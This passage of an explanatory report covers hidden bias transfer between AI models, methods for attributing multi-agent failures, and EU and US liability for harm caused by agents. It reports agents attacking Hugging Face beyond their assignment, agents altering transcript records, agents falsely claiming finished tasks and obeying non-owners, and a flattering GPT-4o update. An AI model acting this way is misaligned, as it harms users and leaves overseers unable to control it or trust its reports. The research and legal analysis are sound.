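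But a bias that is hard to detect is not necessarily powerful. Weckbecker and colleagues measured small changes in how often an agent gave an answer, while Papadopoulos and colleagues counted agents that had written a new cause into their files. The first measure could therefore detect effects that the second would have missed. The hidden bias may also have faded because each agent reworded the message, while the most durable openly stated ideas spread as exact copies.

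Neither study tested the other's defence. A warning about strange ideas might also make agents wary of another agent that keeps praising a number, and a monitor could flag such messages without identifying the animal involved. The studies also used different models. Weckbecker and colleagues used small open models from 2024, and nobody has shown that the bias spreads among current leading models.

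### Filters, different models and records of origin

Filtering works best against visible content, such as flattering answers or false proofs, which can be removed before a student learns from them. Removing words and numbers associated with a trait does not reliably remove the trait, as the experiment with 666 showed. Nief and colleagues cite a more targeted method, which makes the student ignore the parts of the data where its predictions would differ from the teacher's. This stopped the transfer, but it requires access to the teacher and could discard much of what the student was supposed to learn, since a good teacher is useful precisely where it differs from the student.

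Choosing a teacher from a different model family should prevent most hidden transfer during training. The same probably applies to conversation, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. But models with different names may be closely related. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two versions of the OLMo model helped predict the other version's number lists. Two companies that build on the same open model could have the same problem.

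Using a mix of models protects much less against openly stated ideas, since some of the same texts persuaded both Claude and Gemini agents. It also does not remove biases that different models share. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a mixed-model team still amplified bias, more than one of the two single-model teams and less than the other.

Records of where training data came from show a developer which data to exclude and which models to check, though they cannot stop a trait from spreading. A useful record would list the exact model that wrote each batch, that model's starting weights and instructions, any filter applied, and every model later trained on the batch. If OpenAI had kept such records for GPT-4o, it could have excluded everything the faulty April version wrote from later training, including answers that looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues also suggest that safety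 evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from.

Such records would also help after incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson warns that if a model exposed to those events writes training data, traces of its behaviour may get through even a careful filter. OpenAI suspects that reinforcement learning strengthened its agents' habit of leaving notes for one another, and generated data could also pass that habit to later models. The origin of agents' saved notes matters too, because *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that content alone often does not reveal a harmful goal.

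Text from the public web rarely comes with a reliable record of who or what wrote it, so developers also have to test the finished model. They should test it under the same standing instructions that customers will use. Nief and colleagues would have seen almost no sign of their student model's preference for wolves if they had tested it only under the name Qwen.

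## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a team of agents gets something wrong, the log may run to more than a hundred steps, and the mistake can occur many steps before anyone notices it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the agent and step responsible from such a log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer research questions. Software assembled most of the teams, and the logs from those teams have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

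Three experts labelled the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake at t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The labelling took about 84 hours in total. The experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

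Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs for the error using three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and answers. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. The table shows the results averaged over both kinds of team, and over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

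| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at finding the agent, and another was best at finding the step. Seeing the whole log helped the model compare agents, but it often lost track of individual steps. Reading one step at a time kept it focused on detail, but it had to choose an agent before seeing the later steps. On the short logs, when the model did not have the correct answer, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing. On the longest logs, their accuracy was close to zero.

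Even so, the results could help a developer decide what to fix first. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled error 43 per cent of the time. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible.

### Newer methods and fuller logs

Several methods from 2026 trace how an error spreads through a log. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) first has a model list suspicious steps and link each one to the steps that depended on it. The model picks a likely cause, and a second stage examines the steps linked to it. For each of these steps, a model proposes a correction and predicts the final answer that would result. The method selects the step whose correction seems to bring that answer closest to the right one.

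On Who&When's short logs, DCFA found the decisive step 44.8 per cent of the time, averaged over six models. The best earlier method, ECHO, reached 32.3 per cent with the same models and logs. On the long logs, DCFA reached 20.7 per cent and ECHO 16.7 per cent, a difference of about two logs out of 58. DCFA also uses the correct answer to the question, which a developer has during testing but often lacks in real use.

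*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking correctly, but a second agent left out a film when comparing the ranking with another list, so the team answered five instead of six. The method traced the wrong answer back to the comparison. Across all 184 logs, it found the step that caused the failure 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 17.9 per cent for the all-at-once method with the same model. Without the links showing how errors spread, its accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent. On logs of 33 steps or more, the full method found only 17.2 per cent of the errors.

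These results do not show whether DeFA is better than DCFA, because the two teams used different models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both kinds of log.

Fuller records can help as much as a better method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, note that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent reports a wrong figure, an investigator cannot tell whether it misread the figure or was given the wrong one. Chen and colleagues judge that, without these inputs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures.

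A new benchmark of 220 failures includes every agent's inputs and lets an investigator rerun the system. With only the agents' outputs, the main method tested found the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. Adding the inputs and the details of how each system was set up raised these figures to 66 and 30 per cent. Letting the method rerun the system to test suspected causes raised them to 67 and 33 per cent. The failures, method and model were the same, so the first improvement must have come from the added records.

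The way a benchmark creates its failures also affects the scores. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept only those that then failed. Deng and colleagues found that the all-at-once method located 69.7 per cent of these errors, with the same model that had found 17.9 per cent on Who&When. Planted errors may stand out more than natural ones, and their labels are more reliable because the creators tested the effect of each error. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do on natural failures.

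Attribution doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise the instructions of agents that edit spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents succeeded 6 to 15 percentage points more often than they did with instructions revised by an existing method.

### Does every failure have one decisive error?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' low scores come largely from benchmarks that accept only one answer. For the paper, three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For instance, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept it starting by writing code.

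This probably explains some of the low scores, but not all. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well before discussing their labels, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the best method missed two thirds of the steps.

Investigators can also disagree because they use different definitions. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting step 4 would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues look for the step where failure became inevitable, which is step 6, because the checker could still have caught the mistake there. A developer might reasonably fix either agent.

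Both definitions assign the failure to a single agent. *CoLFA* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating the author of the selected step as the responsible agent. This works well enough if one agent made one mistake, but a fault in a shared record can mislead several agents at once.

### Three reviewers and one false entry

Suppose an agent asks to delete some customer records. Three reviewer agents vote on the request without seeing one another's votes, and at least two must approve it. An entry in their shared memory wrongly lists a backup of the records. All three reviewers rely on this entry and approve the deletion, and the records are lost.

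If one reviewer had checked for a backup and refused, the deletion would still have gone ahead, two votes to one, but all three would have refused if the entry had been correct.

If another agent wrote the entry weeks earlier, none of that agent's steps appear in the log of this run. No step in the log is decisive if the other votes are held fixed. Under Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, however, the investigator can also correct whatever comes after the mistake. If the reviewers voted in turn, correcting the first vote and those after it would save the records, so the first reviewer is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the second reviewer is responsible, because that reviewer's approval settled the majority. The three reviewers behaved identically and differ only in when they voted.

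Wang and colleagues allow for failures that no single correction would prevent. In those cases, they choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Here, correcting any one of the three reviewers would not reduce the failure at all, so all three tie.

Under the ordinary but-for test, an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The false entry was a cause, because the records would have survived without it. Removing any single reviewer's approval would not have saved the records, so by this test none of the agents that approved the deletion caused the loss.

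Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this problem using an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that the voters didn't cause the victory. They therefore ask how many other things would have to change before one person's vote became critical:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that action would change the outcome. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any voter on the winning side could change the result by switching, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

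Each of the three reviewers would have a critical vote only if one of the others refused. So k is 1 and each reviewer has a degree of 1/2, while the false entry has a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using this measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause a failure by itself. If the developer added two more reviewers that relied on the same memory, each reviewer's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, but the entry's degree would stay at 1 and the records would be no safer. At least some reviewers would have to check for a backup independently to protect the records.

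The degree of responsibility does not depend on what each agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given the information available beforehand. If a reviewer's information implied a 10 per cent chance that the entry was false, its degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If the reviewer should have checked, and checking would have shown that there was no backup, its degree of blame would be 1/2.

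Judgements of cause also depend on what is normal, as Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) when reviewing later versions of the theory. If reviewers are supposed to trust the memory, the false entry stands out as the cause, but if their instructions tell them to check every backup, their failure to check stands out too.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

The degrees in the example add up to 2.5, so they cannot serve as shares of one loss. The Shapley value, by contrast, divides a fixed total. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally a way to share money that several producers had earned together. For each participant, it averages the amount they add when participants join one at a time, over every possible order.

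In the reviewer example, the participants are the false entry and the three reviewers' failures to check it. The loss occurs once the entry and any two of those failures are present. The entry completes this combination in half of the 24 possible orders, when it comes third or fourth. In the other half, a reviewer's failure completes it, and each of the three does so equally often.

| Measure | False entry | Each reviewer |
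|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value depends on every combination in which a participant matters, whereas the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest change that would make the participant critical. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which harm requires participant 3 together with either 1 or 2. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although 3 is indispensable and the others are interchangeable. The Shapley value is 2/3 for participant 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

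*A Game-Theoretic Account* also notes that degrees of responsibility can be compared between situations, while a Shapley value only ranks participants within one. The Shapley value also depends on which participants the investigator includes. Leaving the false entry out of the example would double each reviewer's share from 1/6 to 1/3, although nothing about the reviewers had changed.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) defends the Shapley value as the only way of dividing a group's blame among its agents that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total blame, swapping two agents' roles must swap their shares, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of every group must receive a larger share. But according to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the Shapley value can assign more blame to agents that simply contribute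 more to the task, which may seem unfair.

Calculating it can also take many tests. With four participants there are 16 combinations, but with 20 there are more than a million. An investigator could sample the combinations, but would still have to know whether the harm would have occurred with each one sampled.

### Tracing a fault through an update

Each of these measures depends on what would have happened if something had been different, which a log does not show. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines an error by what correcting it would have changed, although both the experts and the models worked by reading logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading logs is not enough to tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it, so an investigator has to make the change and rerun the system.

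The replay has to keep everything before the change as it was. If the system regenerates those steps, the agents may write something different, and the investigator can no longer tell which difference mattered. The investigator also needs to replay the unchanged run several times. If the task fails only half the time without the correction, one success with it is little evidence that the correction made the difference.

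Updates add another complication, because the agent under investigation may no longer be the agent that failed. Suppose a developer released a new model to the three reviewers in the same week that the false entry appeared. The timing fits both explanations. The developer could replay the vote 100 times with each combination of model and entry, and might find:

| Harmful approvals in 100 replays | False entry | Corrected entry |
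|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 0 |
| New model | 90 | 0 |

In this invented example, the update and the entry together caused the loss. The old model usually checked for a backup, while the new one tended to rely on the memory. If a developer corrected only the entry, the reviewers would still be likely to accept the next false entry.

*CARE* (2026) proposes this kind of test for customer-service agents. The test varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately, so that a developer can find out what went wrong before retraining the model. Otherwise, the developer might train a sound model to work around a broken tool.

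These tests are possible only if the developer has kept the right records. The table lists the records collected by Chen and colleagues and by *CARE*, along with those needed to trace a fault through memory and training.

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions for each agent | Whether the failure began with an update |
| Everything each agent received, including messages and tool results | Whether an agent misread information or received it wrong |
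| Memory entries read, with their author, date and wording at the time | Whether several agents relied on the same source |
| Origin of the data used in each update | Which data could have taught the behaviour |
| Old model weights and saved states of the system | Whether a correction changes the outcome |

In the reviewer example, the third record matters most because it would show that the three approvals had one source and identify the agent that wrote the entry, even if that agent did not vote.

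Tracing a fault further back, to the training data, is harder. A record of where the data came from can narrow the search, but to show that one batch caused the behaviour, a developer would have to retrain the model without that batch. Replay also requires the old model, which the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face did not have.

### When the log is missing or false

Suppose a log records that a reviewer wrote "a backup exists" but not what the reviewer had read. It may have copied the claim from a false entry or invented it. Both would leave the same log, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. If the two are equally likely, no such method can be right more than half the time, however capable the model it uses.

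This puts a rough ceiling on scores for Who&When. If 21 per cent of its failures each had two equally likely explanations, a perfect method would average about 90 per cent. Current methods score well below that, so they can still improve, but only better records could raise the ceiling. Replaying the run wouldn't settle these cases either, because the investigator would have to guess what the reviewer had read.

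A false log can be worse than a missing one because it may support a convincing but wrong explanation. In the Hugging Face case, agents had altered records in some of the transcripts. Even a method that followed such records perfectly would reconstruct events that never happened. Developers can reduce this risk by having separate software keep the logs where agents cannot edit them. An independent record, such as the memory store's own list of which agents read each entry, could also reveal a mismatch with the logs.

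People outside the company, such as the researchers who studied the German wiki, usually have even less to work with.

An investigation must therefore be able to end without naming a culprit. *CARE* keeps a label for failures with several causes or an unknown one, whereas the methods tested on Who&When have to choose a step even if the log doesn't contain the cause. Wang and colleagues say their method is meant to help people diagnose failures, and warn against using it to decide who is accountable.

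## Who is liable when several agents contributed

A victim can sometimes win compensation even if nobody can identify the step that caused the harm. Suppose company A sells an agent that repairs software, and this agent saves a fix for a common backup fault to a memory that several companies' agents share. The fix wrongly deletes the old copies of files before checking that new ones exist. Company B sells an agent that looks after home computers. Weeks later, B's agent finds the fix and applies it to a customer's laptop. The customer loses ten years of family photographs, which a specialist recovers for 3,000 euros. The customer has never dealt with A and doesn't know that the shared memory exists.

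In the European Union, her best claim would be under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. Liability is strict, so she would have to prove a defect, her damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone had been careless.

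### Is there a product, and is the damage covered?

Software counts as a product under the Directive, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Both agents are therefore products. The fix is harder to classify because the Directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or mere source code. A could argue that its agent only wrote a note and that B's agent did the damage by acting on it. The customer could reply that a repair agent that publishes destructive repairs is itself defective. If the fix was a working program, she could also argue that it had become a component of B's agent, since a component can be intangible. No court has yet ruled on such a case. B has a weaker defence because its own agent deleted the files.

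The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, so it covers the photographs and the cost of recovering them. If the customer had kept a free backup, she would probably have had no material loss to claim. If she had also used the photographs for work, the Directive would not cover them, although it would cover damage to a laptop that she used both for work and at home.

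Under the new rules, only natural persons can claim, not companies, and purely financial losses do not count. Buyers who overpay because sellers' agents keep prices high would therefore have to rely on competition law. Personal injury does include medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter after an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, though that update came too early for the new rules to apply.

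The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore governs most other claims.

### A product that keeps changing

B might say that its agent was sound at the time of sale and picked up the faulty fix later. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 of the Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. The preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms alongside updates (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning and how other products used with it could foreseeably affect it.

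The dispute would therefore depend on whether B controlled the shared memory. A manufacturer controls a component if it authorises or consents to the connection, even if another company supplies the component. B connected its agent to the shared memory, which looks like consent to the service even though B never approved this particular entry. If the customer had made the connection herself, B would have a better argument, because a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection possible or failing to forbid it. But B would lose that argument if it had advertised the memory as a feature. The preamble gives the example of a television maker that presents a video app as included. The maker remains liable for the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

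B could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge available anywhere would have revealed it, even if B lacked that knowledge. This defence looks weak for a false entry in a shared memory, since several experiments described earlier showed how such errors spread. It might be stronger for a trait that passed between models through unrelated data, because researchers still disagree about when that happens.

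Frequent updates also make it harder to tell which rules apply. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that an update after December 9, 2026, may bring an older product under the new rules. But the Directive treats a product as new only after a substantial modification. Where no specific safety rule sets the threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also affect the hazard. If a company retrains its agent every few hours, it could be difficult to tell which version, if any, crossed that threshold.

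A substantial modification can also change who counts as the manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could count as such a modification. A business that did this outside the original maker's control, then sold the result, would be liable as its manufacturer.

### Proving a defect without the logs

The customer cannot see the records that connect her loss to the shared memory, but she may not need them to sue B. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. An agent that deletes photographs when its owner asks for a backup probably meets that test. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the defect typically leads to damage of this kind.

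Her claim against A is harder, because she has to show that A's agent wrote the fix. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

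These duties do not bind companies outside the lawsuit, such as the operator of the shared memory if the customer sues only B. That operator may be the only one who knows which agent wrote the entry. Germany has gone further than the Directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. Third parties can still refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and a refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

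The German rule may face a challenge, because the Directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules except where it allows them. At a hearing in April, before parliament added the rule, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national legislature had the power to add it, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

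If nobody kept a log, the customer cannot get one through disclosure, but she can rely on another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. She then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely.

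B can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence, so a missing log may hurt B more than the customer. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, but the incentive is incomplete because a full log might also prove the customer's case.

### One victim, several payers

If A and B are both liable, the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the customer can collect the full 3,000 euros from either. A's role in the harm does not reduce B's liability to the customer, which would also stay the same if a hacker had planted the fix. After paying, B can seek a contribution from A under national law.

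Suppose a court would assign 60 per cent of the responsibility to A and 40 per cent to B. The table compares joint and several liability with several liability, under which each company owes only its own share.

| | Joint and several | Several only |
|---|---|---|
| Customer receives if both can pay | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Customer receives if A is bankrupt | €3,000 | €1,200 |
| B's final cost if both can pay | €1,200 | €1,200 |
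| B's final cost if A is bankrupt | €3,000 | €1,200 |

Joint liability therefore moves both the risk of A's bankruptcy and the problem of attribution from the customer to B. The customer can be paid without knowing how much A contributed, but B will need evidence of this to recover the 1,800 euros.

B may have no claim against A. If A was a small business supplying a software component, B may have agreed by contract not to pursue A. If A gave its agent away as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to A, but B is still liable for building the software into its own product. Neither arrangement reduces what B owes the customer, because a contract cannot limit a victim's rights under the Directive.

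If manufacturer A is outside the EU, the customer can still claim against its importer or authorised representative, or in some cases the company that stores and ships the product. If she cannot identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

Her rights will still depend on where she lives. On November 3, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished putting the Directive into national law, although Germany had published its act a week earlier. Another 12 of the 27 member states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had said it would meet the December 9 deadline but had published no draft by December 4. Until a state passes its own law, a person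 there generally cannot use the Directive to sue a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which should make it easier for claimants to meet. Britain is not bound by the Directive, but its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. The Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), so any change in the law would come later.

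### How US law would differ

In the United States, the customer could sue for negligence. She would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused her loss. The court would judge the company's conduct, not how its agent behaved. B may have been negligent if it let its agent run untested fixes on customers' computers. A could argue that it had no reason to expect another company to use the fix without testing it. If both companies took reasonable precautions, the negligence claim would fail, but a claim under the EU Directive could still succeed.

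Under the traditional American rule, if two careless parties together cause one injury that a court cannot divide, the victim can collect the full damages from either one. Whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. Many states have limited this rule. California keeps it for economic losses, such as the cost of recovering files, but since 1986 has made each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering.

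Joint liability assumes that both parties contributed, but two companies' agents may each have saved a faulty fix, with no way to tell which one B's agent used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a shot struck his eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not.

The same court extended this idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not discover whose her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of it. Each would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took:

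payment = company's market share × damages

Suppose a drug injures 1,000 people, each of whom loses 3,000 dollars, and one company made 20 per cent of it. The company probably caused about 200 of the injuries, which account for 600,000 dollars of the losses. Paying 20 per cent of every claim also costs it 600,000 dollars, so it pays about the right total, even though it pays many people it never harmed. It has little need to recover money from the other makers, because it pays only its own share. But if the companies in court account for only 80 per cent of the market, each victim recovers 2,400 dollars instead of 3,000.

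This approach would suit few cases involving agents. All the DES on the market carried much the same risk, whereas some agents are much more likely than others to write faulty fixes. Dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones. The rule would fit better if several companies had sold copies of the same faulty model. But courts in many other states have refused to adopt market-share liability.

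Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. B therefore could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose the fix without human involvement. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that A was partly at fault. The customer would still have to prove negligence or another ordinary claim, because AB 316 does not itself make B liable.

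### When nobody knows who was in charge

These rules depend on linking an agent to a company or person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents of Chaos* how easily this link can break. They gave agents running on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to make them misbehave.

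Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and others were vulnerable to someone impersonating the owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when its computer showed otherwise. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, but the secret remained accessible. Logs of such agents might contain orders attributed to the wrong person and actions that never happened.

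Several parties also shared responsibility for how these agents behaved. The developer trained the model, the owner wrote the agent's instructions, and the agent could edit those instructions. OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools, was open source. A victim might therefore find that the model's developer was the only company worth suing. Under the EU Directive, a component maker can escape liability if the fault lay in the design of the product that contained the component, and the developer would probably rely on that.

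Shapira and Wendler's team set out to find failures, so their 11 main cases show what failures can happen, not how often they do. Humans also started most of the agents' actions. The cases still matter for liability because many victims would face the same combination of unclear authority and unreliable records.

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues explains why such failures become harder to handle as more organisations take part. It sorts groups of agents into three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. In the next, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, but none can control the others' agents. In the most open, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, and Reid and colleagues find that some risks there are no existing actor's responsibility.

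The shared memory in the hypothetical could belong to either of the last two tiers. If A and B had both accepted its rules, those rules could require every entry to identify its author and could set in advance how companies would split the cost of a faulty entry. If anyone could write to it anonymously, B might have to pay the customer and have no way to find A. Joint liability therefore gives B a reason to avoid entries whose authors it cannot identify, even if no regulator requires it to.

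In the 2026 incidents, identifying the company behind the agents did not settle whether it was liable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face and wrote to the German wiki, but no official inquiry is known to have published a conclusion about legal responsibility for either incident. The European Commission has confirmed that it received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but this does not establish liability.

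Even if the new EU rules had applied in time, they would have been little help, so any claims would have to rest on other laws. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the EU rules because it is a company, and its private data was copied rather than destroyed or corrupted. The main research model was also never on sale. The wiki's administrator restored the front page each time agents replaced it, so there may have been no material loss to compensate.

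Criminal law raises a further difficulty because most serious crimes require intent. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) counts unauthorised intrusion as an example of criminal behaviour by AI agents, but Micallef Grimaud sees the intent requirement as a hurdle to prosecuting anyone for what an AI system did. A prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the attack, and investigators found no instruction from anyone to carry it out.

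### Can the system itself be responsible?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning acquires rules that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
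3. The maker and operator therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So in some cases nobody is responsible.

The first premise is too strict if it requires predicting the exact act. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for letting it run loose, even if they don't know whom it will bite. Similarly, B could not have predicted this particular fix, but it could have predicted that some entries in a shared memory would be wrong. Responsibility can rest on the decision to let an agent act on unchecked entries.

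B also had more control than the second premise suggests. It could have tested each fix on a spare computer or asked the customer before deleting anything. This reply is weaker if the agent develops a kind of behaviour that nobody had reason to expect. It is weaker still if many companies' agents each take a reasonable step and only the combination causes harm, in which case there may be nobody to blame.

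Strict liability avoids part of the problem because the customer can recover her money without showing that anyone was to blame. But if every agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect, no product was defective and she cannot recover anything under the EU Directive. Strict liability also cannot give victims an admission of wrongdoing, which some people want more than money.

The fourth premise can also be challenged. Companies are not human, but they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and a legislature could in theory give AI agents a similar legal status. Campedelli argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as having agency with computational, social and legal dimensions. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. This suggests they could represent a rule, though recognising a rule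 may not be enough to deserve blame for breaking it.

Making an agent legally liable would do little for the customer unless the agent had money or insurance. It could leave her worse off, because B might transfer the risk to an agent with no assets. If an agent's legal status replaced its owner's liability, it would create the gap that Matthias feared. Requiring owners to insure their agents would be more useful, whether or not an agent can be morally responsible.

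The opposite danger is that blame falls on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

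Suppose B employs someone to approve its agents' riskier actions, and this person receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds per request, too little to test a fix. The log would still show that a human approved the deletion. B's managers, who set the workload and connected the agent to the memory, might not appear in it. The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised against stopping a test in June could be blamed in the same way, although others had designed the test and decided which safeguards to switch off.

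Strict liability offers employees some protection, because the EU Directive makes manufacturers and other businesses pay, whichever employee made the mistake. The customer has less protection, because a court can reduce her compensation if her own negligence contributed to the damage, for example if she failed to install an update that would have prevented it. B might argue that a customer was also negligent if she clicked "allow" when the agent asked to delete her files. Whether she was should depend on what the agent had told her, and an agent that relied on the faulty fix would probably have told her that her photographs were safe.
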